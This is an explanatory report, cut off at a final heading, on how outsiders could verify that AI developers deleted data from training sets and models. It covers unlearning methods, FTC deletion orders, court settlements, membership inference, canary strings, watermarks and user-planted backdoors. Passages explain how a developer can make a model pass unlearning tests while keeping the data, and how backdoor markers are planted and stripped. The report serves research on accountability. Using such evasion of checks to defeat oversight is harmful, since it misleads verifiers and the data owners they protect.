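# How outsiders could verify that an AI developer removed data from its datasets and models

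## What removing data means and what an outsider can see

Verifying data removal means checking, from outside a company, whether an AI developer has taken particular data out of its datasets and the models it trained on them. Individuals can request removal under European data protection law, which gives them a right to have companies erase their personal data. Publishers request it because they object to unlicensed use of their work, and regulators and courts sometimes order it. The developer then reports that the data is gone. Whoever asked for the removal sees that report and perhaps a chat window for questioning the model.

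Outsiders have little to go on, because a model does not store documents as separate records. The kind of model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training runs through the data in batches and, after each batch, adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model predicts that batch better. Each adjustment is called a training step. By the end, the traces of any one document are spread across the parameters and mixed with the traces of all the others. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) therefore warn in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that deleting information from a model is nothing like deleting an entry from a database. Erasing the stored file does not remove its influence on the model, as Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, and the party who asked for removal rarely gets to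 observe the training process or the inside of the model.

### Three claims of removal

A developer that says "we removed your data" may mean that it deleted the stored files, that its model no longer depends on the data, or that its model no longer repeats the data. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false.

Even a claim to have deleted files can be wrong. Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation that archives web pages, and AI companies use its archives as training data. The New York Times asked it in July 2023 to remove the paper's articles, and that November a Times spokesperson said that Common Crawl had complied. Two years later The Atlantic found many Times articles still in the archives. PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* recounts these events. Common Crawl denied lying to publishers and said that it cannot edit its archive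 files after publication without breaking their integrity, so it filters the affected addresses out of later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its public tools. The Times spokesperson has since said that, as the paper understands it, Common Crawl has deleted most of the articles and is still working on the rest, which is hard to reconcile with Common Crawl's statement that it cannot edit the files. Anyone willing to search these archives could have checked whether the articles were gone, because the archives are public, but a developer's own training corpus is usually private.

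The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), consulted the industry on people's rights over generative AI. Developers mostly replied that retraining a model to erase someone's data would be impractical or infeasible, and that output filters should handle erasure instead, according to the ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, from December 2024. A filter changes what users see, but the person's data can remain in the dataset files and the model's parameters.

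A model can also produce material that its developer left out of the training data. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image model trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. The model can still draw him on request because some personal photographs in the training set showed him. A language model can also generate a phone number that its developer removed from the data, because it learned the format from other numbers. A verifier who gets a model to produce a familiar-looking passage therefore does not by itself prove that the developer lied about removing the data.

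### Exact unlearning, approximate unlearning and output suppression

Machine unlearning is the research field that tries to change a trained model so that chosen training data no longer influences it. Its strictest form, exact unlearning, means retraining all or part of the model without that data. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition. Let *D* be the full dataset, *F* the part to be removed, and *A* the training procedure. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the data, so *A*(*D*) is a probability distribution over the models that training could produce. Unlearning is exact when the new model's distribution is the same as *A*(*D* − *F*), the distribution that results from training without *F*. Retraining from scratch always meets this definition, but it takes roughly as much computation as the original run.

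A variant of retraining called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) takes less computation. The developer splits the data into shards, trains a sub-model on each, and combines their answers. If the unwanted data sits in one shard, only that shard's sub-model needs retraining. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) compares a model to a Lego castle built with bricks borrowed from friends. When a friend wants the bricks back, the builder can take down the whole castle or, if each friend's bricks are in a single wall, just that wall. The developer must adopt this scheme before training, because a model trained in the ordinary way cannot be converted to it.

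Exact unlearning supports the claim that the model no longer depends on the data, at least for the copies the developer found and removed. It does not show whether the files remain on a backup drive. It also cannot guarantee that the model will never produce something similar, as the Mickey Mouse case illustrates.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing parameters instead of retraining, aiming for a model close to the one retraining would have produced. "Close" can mean having similar parameters, or only behaving similarly on inputs related to the removed data. One technique records how much each training batch changed the parameters and later subtracts the changes from batches that contained the unwanted data. This is quick, but the data also influenced later updates, and that influence remains. Another technique uses second derivatives of the model's error to estimate what the parameters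 would have been without the data, then adjusts them towards that estimate.

Either way, the developer can make only the weaker claim that any remaining dependence on the data is small by some chosen measure, under assumptions a verifier would have to examine. Bogen and colleagues add that nearly all methods backed by mathematical proofs come from supervised learning, where a model sorts inputs into fixed categories, and do not carry over directly to generative models. Thudi and colleagues object to judging unlearning by a model's parameters at all, because different datasets can produce the same parameters.

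Output suppression tries to stop a model from showing the influence of data without removing that influence. A developer can train the model further to steer it away from certain content, or put a filter around it. Suppression is the pragmatic choice according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, because true removal often requires changing every parameter and nobody can easily guarantee that it is complete. Suppression supports only the claim that the model no longer repeats the data, and it supports that claim imperfectly. It can even conflict with the other two claims. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman, as Bogen and colleagues observe, so the system as a whole still holds the information. Similarly, a developer that blocks passages from a newspaper may need to keep the passages, or fingerprints of them, for comparison.

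### An example: 10,000 articles in a billion documents

Suppose a publisher wants a developer to remove 10,000 of its articles from a corpus of one billion documents. The developer trained one model on the corpus, going through it once, in random order, in 100,000 steps of 10,000 documents each. The publisher's articles make up one in 100,000 documents, so on average one appeared every ten steps. About 9,500 of the steps contained at least one of the articles.

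Because the training order is random, the earliest of the articles will have appeared at around the tenth step, so exact unlearning from the last state saved before then means redoing almost all of the training. Shards might not help either. If the developer had split the corpus at random into 100 shards, each would hold about 100 of the articles, and every shard would need retraining. Keeping each publisher's work together in one shard would have reduced the retraining to about one per cent of the original training.

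Someone must also decide how far the request extends. It lists 10,000 articles, but other sites in the corpus may quote, summarise or republish them. Bogen and colleagues make the same point about retraining a model without Spiderman. A developer can remove every copyrighted picture it identifies and still leave in photographs of people in Spiderman costumes.

### Careless developers and cheating developers

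This kind of check involves three parties. The data owner, here the publisher, requests the deletion. The developer holds the data and the model, and claims to have complied. The verifier checks that claim, and may be a regulator, a court's expert, an auditor, a civil society group or the publisher itself. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses a closely related problem. It defines "proof-of-training-data" as any protocol that lets a model's trainer convince a verifier which data produced a given set of weights. Here, the developer has to convince the verifier that the publisher's articles are not among that data.

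How hard it is to verify removal depends on whether the developer is careless or cheating. A careless developer deletes the articles from the main corpus but overlooks a second copy under another web address, or a dataset that a different team saved last year. It isn't trying to mislead anyone, so a verifier who samples its files and interviews its engineers has a fair chance of finding the mistake. A cheating developer knows that the articles are still there and shapes the evidence to hide them. It has a motive, because retraining is expensive. Thudi and colleagues assume a cheating trainer who holds every saved model state, every data point and every setting, and who wants to prove that it retrained even though it left the model unchanged. Zhou and colleagues have shown that a developer can make a model's answers pass tests for unlearning while its internal representations of the data stay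 intact.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. Auditors who offer limited assurance take the company's statements largely at face value. With moderate assurance, they can catch negligence and sloppiness, assuming the company is not actively deceiving them. High assurance should expose most concealment, and very high assurance should hold up against deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that high and very high assurance were not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

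### Five levels of access

What a verifier can learn also depends on what the developer lets them access. The levels of access below are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to obtain, though a verifier may have one without the ones before it.

1. Questions to the model. The verifier types prompts and reads the answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, note that this does not allow an auditor to study a filter separately from the rest of the system. If the model declines to quote one of the publisher's articles, the verifier cannot tell a retrained model from a filtered one.
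2. Model weights. The verifier can run the model without the filter, examine its internal activity, and train it further to see whether suppressed material comes back. Access of this kind usually does not include the training data, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).
3. Training data. The verifier can search the corpus for the 10,000 articles. A clean result describes the corpus on the developer's disk today, which need not be the corpus that produced the model.
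4. Training records. These are logs of the data order, the settings and the saved model states of a run. They tie the data to the weights, because a verifier can repeat some of the steps and compare the results with the log.
5. Premises and machines. The verifier visits data centres, inspects storage, interviews staff and compares the computing power used with the training runs declared. This is the most direct way to look for copies that the developer has not mentioned.

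### Hashes, commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and attestations

Developers tend to resist the deeper levels of access, citing trade secrets or the privacy of other people in the data. Four technical tools may let a developer prove some claims without giving outsiders full access.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function* explains that a hash function turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for SHA-256. *Cryptographic hash function*, from the US standards institute NIST, adds the requirement that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. Changing one comma in an article changes its hash, so hashes are very good at exposing alterations but can't be used to recognise a reformatted copy.

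A commitment is a published value that ties a developer to specific data without revealing it. The developer can make one by hashing its dataset together with a secret random number. It can later reveal both so that others can check them against the commitment, but it cannot substitute different data.

NIST describes a zero-knowledge proof as a way to prove that a mathematical statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that no file in a committed dataset has the same hash as any of the 10,000 articles, without showing anyone the dataset.

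An attestation is a statement, signed by secure hardware, about which program ran on which inputs. *RFC 9334*, published by the internet standards body IETF, describes a scheme in which a machine produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence, and whoever must rely on the machine decides whether to trust it. That trust depends in large part on trusting the chip's maker.

### Five ways to answer the publisher

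People who have thought about the publisher's problem would give it different advice. Some would accept a sworn declaration from the developer, with severe penalties if it is false. Others would test the finished model for signs that it still depends on the articles or repeats them. Others would have the developer commit to its datasets and training records, and re-run parts of the training to check them. Some would demand a zero-knowledge proof or a hardware attestation, so that the data and the model can stay secret. Others would control what goes into the corpus instead of relying on deletion after training.

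## The case for a sworn declaration backed by penalties

Regulators and courts normally check deletion by having the developer declare in writing that it deleted the data, and punishing it if the declaration turns out to be false. In the United States, a company officer often signs under penalty of perjury, which makes a knowing lie a crime. The developer usually also has to keep records, which investigators can demand later. Employees who know the declaration is false can go to a lawyer or a journalist.

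A declaration can cover the developer's stored files, which nobody can inspect by testing a model. If the publisher's 10,000 articles are still on a backup drive, the developer's own engineers can find them by checking the drive. Leftover files matter even if no current model depends on them, because the developer could train its next model on them. Mary Rasenberger, who heads the Authors Guild, said the AI developer Anthropic had to delete the pirated books at issue in a lawsuit against it "so they're not mistakenly used again". Rasenberger was quoted in *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

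Declarations are also inexpensive and need no new technology. The developer does not have to prepare for one before training, as it would with sharding, and signing one reveals no trade secrets. The developer also does the searching, and it knows where its data is. A chief executive who could go to prison for a false statement has good reason to ask the engineers how they searched, what they found and whether another team saved a copy.

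### Deletion orders since 2019

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, used to let companies keep the algorithms they had built from improperly gathered data, even when it made them delete the data. The law firm Weil cites Google and YouTube, which kept technology trained on data they had allegedly collected from children unlawfully. Lawyers call an order to delete the models as well "algorithmic disgorgement". The World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, explains the remedy on the grounds that a company that keeps such a model also keeps the gains from its misconduct.

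The FTC applied the stricter remedy in November 2019 to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained the data of Facebook users and their friends through an app. The FTC's *Final Order* required the firm to delete the data and "any information or work product, including any algorithms or equations" that came even partly from it. The firm had ten days from the order's effective date to do this, and thirty days to confirm the deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It also had to name everyone it had shared the data with. The FTC could copy documents and computer files about the firm's role and assets, and the firm had to supply the passwords.

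The order's terms were demanding, but hardly anyone was left to obey them. Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never responded to the FTC's complaint, according to the Benton Institute. The threat of a penalty does little to deter a company that has stopped operating. The FTC had more leverage in its separate settlements with Alexander Nix, the firm's former chief executive, and Aleksandr Kogan, who developed the app. Both agreed to destroy the data and the algorithms derived from it, according to the FTC's opinion in the case, and both could still be held accountable for a breach.

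The next company, Everalbum, was still in business, running a photo storage app called Ever and developing face recognition software. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* covered "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users. Everalbum had thirty days from the date of the order in May 2021 to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. It had ninety days to delete the models and any face embeddings (strings of numbers that software computes from a face in order to recognise it) that users had not consented to. Everalbum had to give the FTC a sworn statement for each of these deletions. If another law required it to keep something, it had to describe what it was keeping, name the law, and swear to the deletion once that requirement ended.

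The FTC could also check up on Everalbum, which had to keep all the records needed to demonstrate compliance and produce records or further sworn reports within ten days of a request. FTC staff could interview anyone at the company who agreed to talk, and could pose as customers without warning. The FTC had no power to fine Everalbum for a first offence, as Weil points out, so the company paid nothing for the original conduct. But it accepted that it might owe civil penalties for each violation of the order, so lying about the deletion would have been a considerable financial risk.

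A year later, on 5 May 2022, Doug Aley, chief executive of Everalbum (by then renamed Paravision), signed a compliance report under penalty of perjury. Paravision wrote one sentence about deletion, stating that it had "timely submitted written statements to the Commission confirming it deleted the data". It also declared that it had trained none of the technology it sells on data from Ever. It did not say in the report how many models it had destroyed or how its staff had identified them, though it may have done so in the earlier statements.

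Most of the file consists of slips on which employees acknowledged receiving a copy of the order. Each slip identifies someone who knew what the company had to destroy and might speak up if it had not done so, but the slips are not evidence of deletion.

Several similar orders followed. The FTC lists five companies or products whose owners had to delete models or algorithms trained on data that they had improperly obtained or kept:

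- Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children from WeightWatchers
- Edmodo, an education platform
- Ring, which sells doorbell cameras
- Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant
- Avast, an antivirus company

### The FTC's change of direction

The FTC has since become less willing to order deletion. Its proposed *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), filed in court on 30 March, would settle a privacy case against the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. The companies would have to stop misrepresenting how they collect, share and delete personal data. They would also have to file sworn compliance reports and keep records, but they would not have to delete or pay anything.

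Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, told a privacy conference on the same day that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", according to Hughes and Whitford (2026), *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*. He added that no option had been ruled out, but that "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem". Hughes and Whitford also point out that the FTC required no deletion in a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy, though it had often required deletion under its previous chair, Lina Khan.

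Much of the force of a sworn declaration comes from the order behind it, because a company that breaks an FTC order faces civil penalties. If a company volunteered a false statement without being under an order, prosecutors or plaintiffs would need some other legal ground to punish it.

### Clarifai and the OkCupid photos

The OkCupid case soon produced a voluntary statement of this kind. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler, the founder of the facial-recognition company Clarifai, was looking for training data and wrote to Maxwell Krohn, a co-founder of OkCupid, that the site "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this". OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. The FTC alleged that OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million user photos, along with location and other information, and set no formal limits on their use. OkCupid's privacy policy did not permit this.

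The New York Times revealed the transfer in 2019, and the FTC then opened an investigation. The FTC alleged that OkCupid and Match had been trying to conceal the transfer since September 2014 and had tried to obstruct the investigation. It also alleged that OkCupid had told the press and its users that it was not involved with Clarifai. The FTC had to go to court to make OkCupid hand over information. It did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, and Clarifai was not a party to the settlement.

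Clarifai nevertheless certified to the FTC on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the data, according to a document seen by Reuters (*AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*, 2026). On 16 April it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos and had never passed the data on to anyone else. Trahan called this "a step in the right direction" and said the FTC should never have settled for less.

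Nobody appears to have checked Clarifai's deletions. Neither Reuters nor The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* mentions an inspection by the FTC, Trahan's office or anyone else. Clarifai did not answer when Reuters asked how many models it had deleted and how long they had been in use. The Next Web notes that it is also unknown whether the models survive elsewhere, through licensing to other companies or in derived models.

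A false claim about the photos would probably be easier to prosecute than a false claim about the models. Reuters reported that the document sent to the FTC concerned the data, while the statement about the models went to Trahan's office. In the United States, knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime even without an oath. The same law covers statements to Congress more narrowly, mainly in administrative matters and authorised investigations, so it may not cover an answer to one representative's office.

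Supporters of declarations could still count this case as a modest success. Although no order required Clarifai to delete anything, it committed itself in writing within weeks of the settlement. If a former employee ever produces a copy of the photos, the FTC could use that document against the company. But the FTC would have learned much more by asking for a list of the models.

### The pirated books in Bartz v. Anthropic

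The deletion terms in the largest copyright settlement to date are just as brief. In Bartz v. Anthropic, authors sued over pirated books that the company had downloaded from the online collections Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), it must also destroy the original files and "any copies that originate from the torrented copies". It may keep copies it made by scanning books. It must destroy the files and certify in writing to the authors' lawyers that it has done so within thirty days of the final judgment.

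The parties did not require anyone to swear to this certificate, describe the search or let an outsider inspect the storage. Anthropic must give the certificate to the lawyers but need not publish it, so an author whose book was among the files may never see it.

The agreement also exempts files that Anthropic has a legal duty to preserve. About a hundred authors and publishers who left the settlement have filed their own lawsuits, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), a blog post for writers, and the downloaded files could be evidence in those suits. To certify honestly, Anthropic might therefore have to state that some copies still exist, and the authors in the settlement would then have to wait for a second certificate.

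The settlement does not require Anthropic to delete or change any model. Anthropic states in the agreement that no part of the two collections was in the training corpus of any language model that it released commercially. This statement does not cover models that Anthropic used only for research or internally. Some class members objected that the settlement should do more, and one asked for the deletion of AI models. A judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California overruled these objections on 20 July 2026 because the requests went beyond the scope of the settlement (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). The judge cited Anthropic's statement about its training data in response, and the order contains no sign that anyone tested it.

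If the certificate proved false, the authors could go back to the court, which kept its power to enforce the settlement. They could also sue again if Anthropic later trained a model on the same files, because they gave up only claims about conduct up to 25 August 2025. According to the notice sent to class members, damages under copyright law can range from $200 to $150,000 per work, and the settlement covers 482,460 works.

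### Certificates that proved false

Companies have given false assurances of deletion before. In December 2015 The Guardian reported that Cambridge Analytica was using Facebook data collected by Aleksandr Kogan's app. Facebook removed the app and demanded certifications from Kogan and Cambridge Analytica that they had destroyed the data, and both provided them. In March 2018 Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, went public in The Observer and The New York Times, and the Times reported that it had seen some of the surviving data. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told the US Senate the next month that Facebook had considered the matter closed and should not have taken the firm's word for it.

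Google's false assurance looks more like carelessness. In 2010 the company admitted that its Street View cars, which photograph streets for its maps, had also recorded fragments of emails and other data from unprotected Wi-Fi networks. It promised the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that it would delete the British data, and later said it had. In July 2012 Google told the ICO it still had some, which its staff had found while checking a stock of thousands of disks by hand.

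An oath would probably not have helped in Google's case, because perjury requires a person to state something they do not believe, and whoever signed for Google may well have believed the disks were gone. Civil penalties for breaking an order do not depend on proving a lie, so they give a company some reason to search harder, though a company that searches in good faith can still miss a disk.

Defenders of declarations reply that both falsehoods came to light and had consequences. Cambridge Analytica announced its closure within two months of Wylie's disclosures, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the FTC a $5 billion penalty in a wider privacy case prompted by the scandal. In 2013 the ICO ordered Google to delete the remaining data within 35 days or risk contempt of court, but did not fine it. Defenders can add that Cambridge Analytica gave its assurances to another company, not under a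 regulator's order. A sworn statement to the FTC carries more risk for the person who signs it.

This reply is partly fair, but two exposed cases are little help in estimating how often false certificates go undetected. An insider revealed one, and the company itself reported the other. The party that had accepted the assurance didn't discover the problem by checking in either case. If other developers have lied and nobody has revealed it, their certificates look the same as honest ones.

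### When lying would pay

The penalty needed to deter lying depends on the chance of exposure. Let *S* be the amount a developer saves by lying, *P* the amount it loses if the lie is exposed, and *q* the probability of exposure. In purely financial terms, lying pays when *S* is greater than *q* × *P*.

Suppose retraining without the publisher's articles would cost $50 million and a lie has a one in ten chance of being discovered. The penalty would then have to exceed $500 million to deter the developer. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty for violating an FTC order was $53,088, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. Three years of a single continuing violation would come to about $58 million, far less than the penalty needed.

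Copyright damages might be enough. If a court found that the developer had infringed the copyright in all 10,000 articles and counted each as a separate work, the most common award of $750 per work would total only $7.5 million. The maximum of $150,000 per work, which courts reserve for wilful infringement, would total $1.5 billion. A false declaration would help to show that the infringement was wilful, so a developer that signed one would risk higher damages.

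Perjury carries up to five years in prison under federal law, in addition to any financial penalties, and a convicted chief executive would have to serve that sentence personally. This is a strong reason to have a named person sign. The threat deters less if the engineers who know the data is still there sign nothing and the chief executive does not ask them.

A false declaration is more likely to be exposed if it is detailed. An employee may not know whether "we deleted the data" is true, but if the declaration says that the company destroyed four models on a certain date, the employee may remember a fifth. The publisher could ask the developer to state which storage systems it searched, how it recognised copies, and what happened to every model it trained on the articles. The engineer who ran the search could sign the declaration along with the chief executive. The FTC set a small precedent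 when it made Everalbum itemise whatever it kept for legal reasons.

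## The case for testing the finished model

A developer's declaration that it removed data depends on what its staff found and chose to report. Supporters of testing would look for evidence in the model itself. If the publisher's articles still affect the model's behaviour, an outsider may be able to measure the effect, even if the developer has declared the articles removed.

Testing needs little cooperation from the developer, because many tests work through the interface customers already use. Mazhar and Galhotra (2026) argue in *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning* that a practical test has to work through such an interface and within a limited number of queries. The publisher's expert and the developer's expert can run the same test and compare their results. Testing can also expose a careless developer who signs a false declaration in good faith.

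Ideally, the publisher should test the model both before and after requesting deletion. A clean result after the request means more if the same test found a clear trace of the articles beforehand, because the publisher then knows the test could detect them.

### How membership inference works

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. It relies on the fact that a model usually predicts a text slightly better if it was trained on that text.

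A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To score an article, the verifier feeds it to the model and notes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The article's loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

loss = −(1/*n*) × [log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ]

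Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gives token *i*. A lower loss means better prediction. If the model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the loss would be 2.30, and at one in eight it would be 2.08.

A low loss alone proves little, because a model can predict some texts, such as weather reports, well without having trained on them. The verifier therefore needs comparable texts that the developer cannot have used. Suppose the publisher has 1,000 unpublished articles of the same kind. The verifier measures the model's loss on each one and sets a threshold that only ten fall below. It then flags the disputed article if the model's loss on it is below that threshold.

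The false positive rate is the share of unused items that a test wrongly flags, which is 1% in this example. The true positive rate is the share of used items that it correctly flags. A stricter threshold lowers both rates. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) treat the procedure as a hypothesis test. The verifier assumes that the developer trained without the article, and rejects that assumption only if it makes the observed score very unlikely. A court would want a very low false positive rate, because each false positive means accusing an honest developer.

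The verifier can improve the test with a reference model, a similar model trained without the article. Subtracting one model's loss from the other's removes much of the difference that arises because some texts are harder to predict than others.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested this method with an almost ideal reference. They repeated a late stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to add to the training data. The institute's own model served as the reference because it had trained on the same data in the same order, except for the added documents.

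Their main results are for documents that were new to the model and inserted only once. In 85% of these pairs, the model's predictions improved more for the inserted document than for its partner. But the improvement was small compared with the variation between documents, and at a false positive rate of 1% the test flagged only 3.8% of the inserted documents. Tests without a reference model flagged at most 1.6%.

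The method worked much better on collections. With 13 matched pairs and a perfect reference, a verifier would have an 80% chance of detecting that the developer had trained on the collection, at a false positive rate of 5%. An outsider would not have a perfect reference, but 14 pairs would be enough with a model trained on the same data in a different order. With only the saved model from before the late training stage, the verifier would need 87 pairs.

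A publisher with 10,000 articles could easily supply that many, but it would also need a suitable reference model and matching articles that the developer had not used. Whether outsiders can obtain these for a commercial model is disputed.

Repetition also makes detection more likely. The test flagged 41% of the scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues inserted four times and 79% of those they inserted eight times, although each figure is based on only about a hundred pairs. Articles that many other sites have republished should therefore be easier to detect.

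### Planted markers and the rank test

A data owner can avoid searching for matching texts by planting a marker, called a canary, before the developer collects the data. Suppose the publisher generates 1,000 random strings of characters and picks one at random. It hides this string in the code of an article's web page, where a crawler will collect it but readers will not see it. The publisher keeps the other 999 secret. Later it measures the model's loss on each of the 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest loss to highest.

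If the developer did not train on the published string, the string has no advantage over the other 999, so its probability of coming first is 0.001. If it does come first, either the developer trained on it or a one-in-a-thousand coincidence occurred. The publisher could also decide in advance to count any place in the top ten, which raises the false positive rate to 1%. For *N* strings and a cut-off at place *k*, the false positive rate is at most *k*/*N*.

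This holds for any model. A model may predict some random strings unusually well, but only *k* strings can occupy the top *k* places, and the publisher's draw had at most a *k*/*N* chance of picking one of them. The verifier does not need a reference model or any knowledge of the other training data. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues accept the rank test, although they reject ordinary membership inference as proof against a commercial developer.

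The publisher must draw the string uniformly at random, and the string must be meaningless, so that nobody writes about it and gives the model another way to learn it. The developer might also suspect the publisher of choosing the 999 alternatives afterwards from strings that the model predicts badly. The publisher can address this by publishing a commitment to the full list before any crawler visits the page.

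If the data was really removed, the planted string should be equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000. A string that ranked first before the deletion request might rank 412th afterwards. One such result is weak evidence, but the publisher can plant a canary in each of 20 articles, drawing each canary from a separate list of 1,000 strings. After removal, about two of the 20 should rank in the top 100 of their lists. Eight or more would do so by chance only about once in 2,400 tests.

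A very poor rank should also arouse suspicion. In *Compared to What?* (2026), models that had undergone approximate unlearning gave the correct answers far lower probabilities than models that had never learned the facts in question. If canaries behave the same way, a developer that suppresses a string instead of removing it may push it towards 1,000th place. After genuine removal, 1,000th place is as unlikely as first, so the publisher could decide in advance to treat both ends of the list as suspicious.

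The rank test requires the model's probabilities, which an ordinary chat window does not show. It also tests only for the canary string, and a developer that strips hidden code from web pages before training will discard that string and keep the article.

A watermark is harder to separate from the text. The publisher uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and slightly favours green words when it prepares a text for release. A model trained on enough of this text will also favour green words, and the publisher can count them in the model's answers. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage contains 28 green words where chance would produce about nine. The probability of this happening by chance is about seven in 100 trillion.

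The method can reportedly detect training on watermarked text even when only 5% of the training data is watermarked. The publisher's articles, however, make up only about 0.001% of the documents in the example corpus. A newspaper may also object to a watermark that changes its journalists' choice of words.

### Users who mark their own data

Sommer, Song and colleagues (2022) designed *Athena*, a complete verification scheme based on planted markers, for services that train a model on many users' data. It works even if only a few users take part.

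1. Before uploading their data, each participating user picks a secret pattern, such as four pixels in certain positions, and a target label. The user adds the pattern to some of their pictures and changes the labels of those pictures to the target label.
2. The developer trains its model in the normal way. The model learns to give the target label to any picture with the pattern. This is known as a backdoor.
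3. The user tests the backdoor with new pictures to make sure that it works, and then asks the developer to delete their data.
4. After the developer reports that it has done so, the user submits more pictures with the pattern and counts how often the model returns the target label.

Let *p* be the probability of getting the target label if the developer kept the data, and *q* the probability if it deleted the data. The user can estimate *p* before requesting deletion, and can estimate *q* by trying a pattern that the model has never seen.

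Sommer and colleagues tested the scheme on four image datasets and two text datasets, with 5% of users taking part and each marking half of their data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories, the chance that a query returned the target label was 95.67% if the developer had kept the data (*p*) and 7.75% if it had deleted them (*q*). In 30 queries, that averages about 29 target labels for a developer that kept the data and about two for an honest one. To keep the false positive rate below one in a thousand, the user should accuse the developer only after nine or more target labels, a threshold that a developer that kept the data would almost always reach. The markers lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures by about half a percentage point.

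Ordinary membership inference did far worse. With the same number of queries and false positive rate, it missed about 95% of the CIFAR-10 cases in which the developer had kept the data.

These error rates for the backdoor test use average values of *p* and *q*, but individual users' results were less reliable. A single user on CIFAR-10 would fail to detect that the developer had kept their data about 4% of the time. Some users whose data the developer had deleted still saw their target label often, probably because another user had chosen a similar pattern and the same label, so they could have accused an honest developer. Pooling the results of three users reduced the rate of missed detections on CIFAR-10 to below one in 100,000.

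A cheating developer could also try to remove the backdoors and keep the rest of the data. Sommer and colleagues tested three such defences on CIFAR-10. The most effective one discarded suspicious training pictures and retrained the model. It reduced *p* to 59%, but 30 queries were still enough to expose the developer almost every time. However, in a simulation where the developer discarded 70% of the marked pictures, *p* fell to 25% and the test missed about 80% of failures to delete.

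The scheme also assumes that the developer cannot tell who is sending a query. Otherwise the developer could keep a separate model without that user's data and use it only to answer that user's queries.

Sommer and colleagues suggest that the FTC could recruit people to plant marked photos with a company such as Clearview AI, which sells face recognition, and later check whether the company had honoured their deletion requests. This would give the regulator evidence that does not come from the company. But the FTC would have to plan ahead. OkCupid's users, for example, would have had to mark their photos before the 2014 transfer to Clarifai for this method to check Clarifai's deletion.

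### Model seeding

When a backdoor disappears, it shows only that the marked samples no longer affect the model. *SMS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that this limitation matters most when a developer uses approximate unlearning. In one experiment, the model's accuracy fell much faster on the backdoored samples than on the genuine samples it was supposed to unlearn. A user could therefore see the backdoor disappear while the model still depended on their genuine pictures.

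Their alternative, model seeding, puts the marker inside the genuine samples. Each user blends a faint secret image, called a seed, into their own pictures and leaves the labels unchanged. The developer then trains the model to classify pictures as usual and, at the same time, to reconstruct each picture from the model's internal representation of it. To reconstruct the pictures well, the model has to learn the seeds too. The user trains a small program to recognise their seed in the reconstructions. If the program finds the seed before the deletion request but not afterwards, the user concludes that the developer has removed the pictures.

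Wang and colleagues tested this on three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, the program found the seed in 97.67% of cases before unlearning and in none after the developer retrained the model without the pictures. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, the rate fell from 95.38% to 2.05%. The difference was much less distinct with membership inference, whose score on CIFAR-10 fell only from 77% to 68% after unlearning by SISA, the sharded form of retraining.

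Seeding depends more on the developer than the other tests do. The developer has to add the reconstruction task before training, which made training take about 40% longer in these experiments. Wang and colleagues also assume that the developer trains honestly and cheats only when it is supposed to unlearn. They acknowledge that an untrustworthy developer might erase the seed but keep the rest of the picture's influence, which is the weakness they set out to fix in backdoors. They argue that a seed is harder to isolate because it acts like an ordinary feature of the picture. Their experiments cover only image classifiers.

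### Extraction tests
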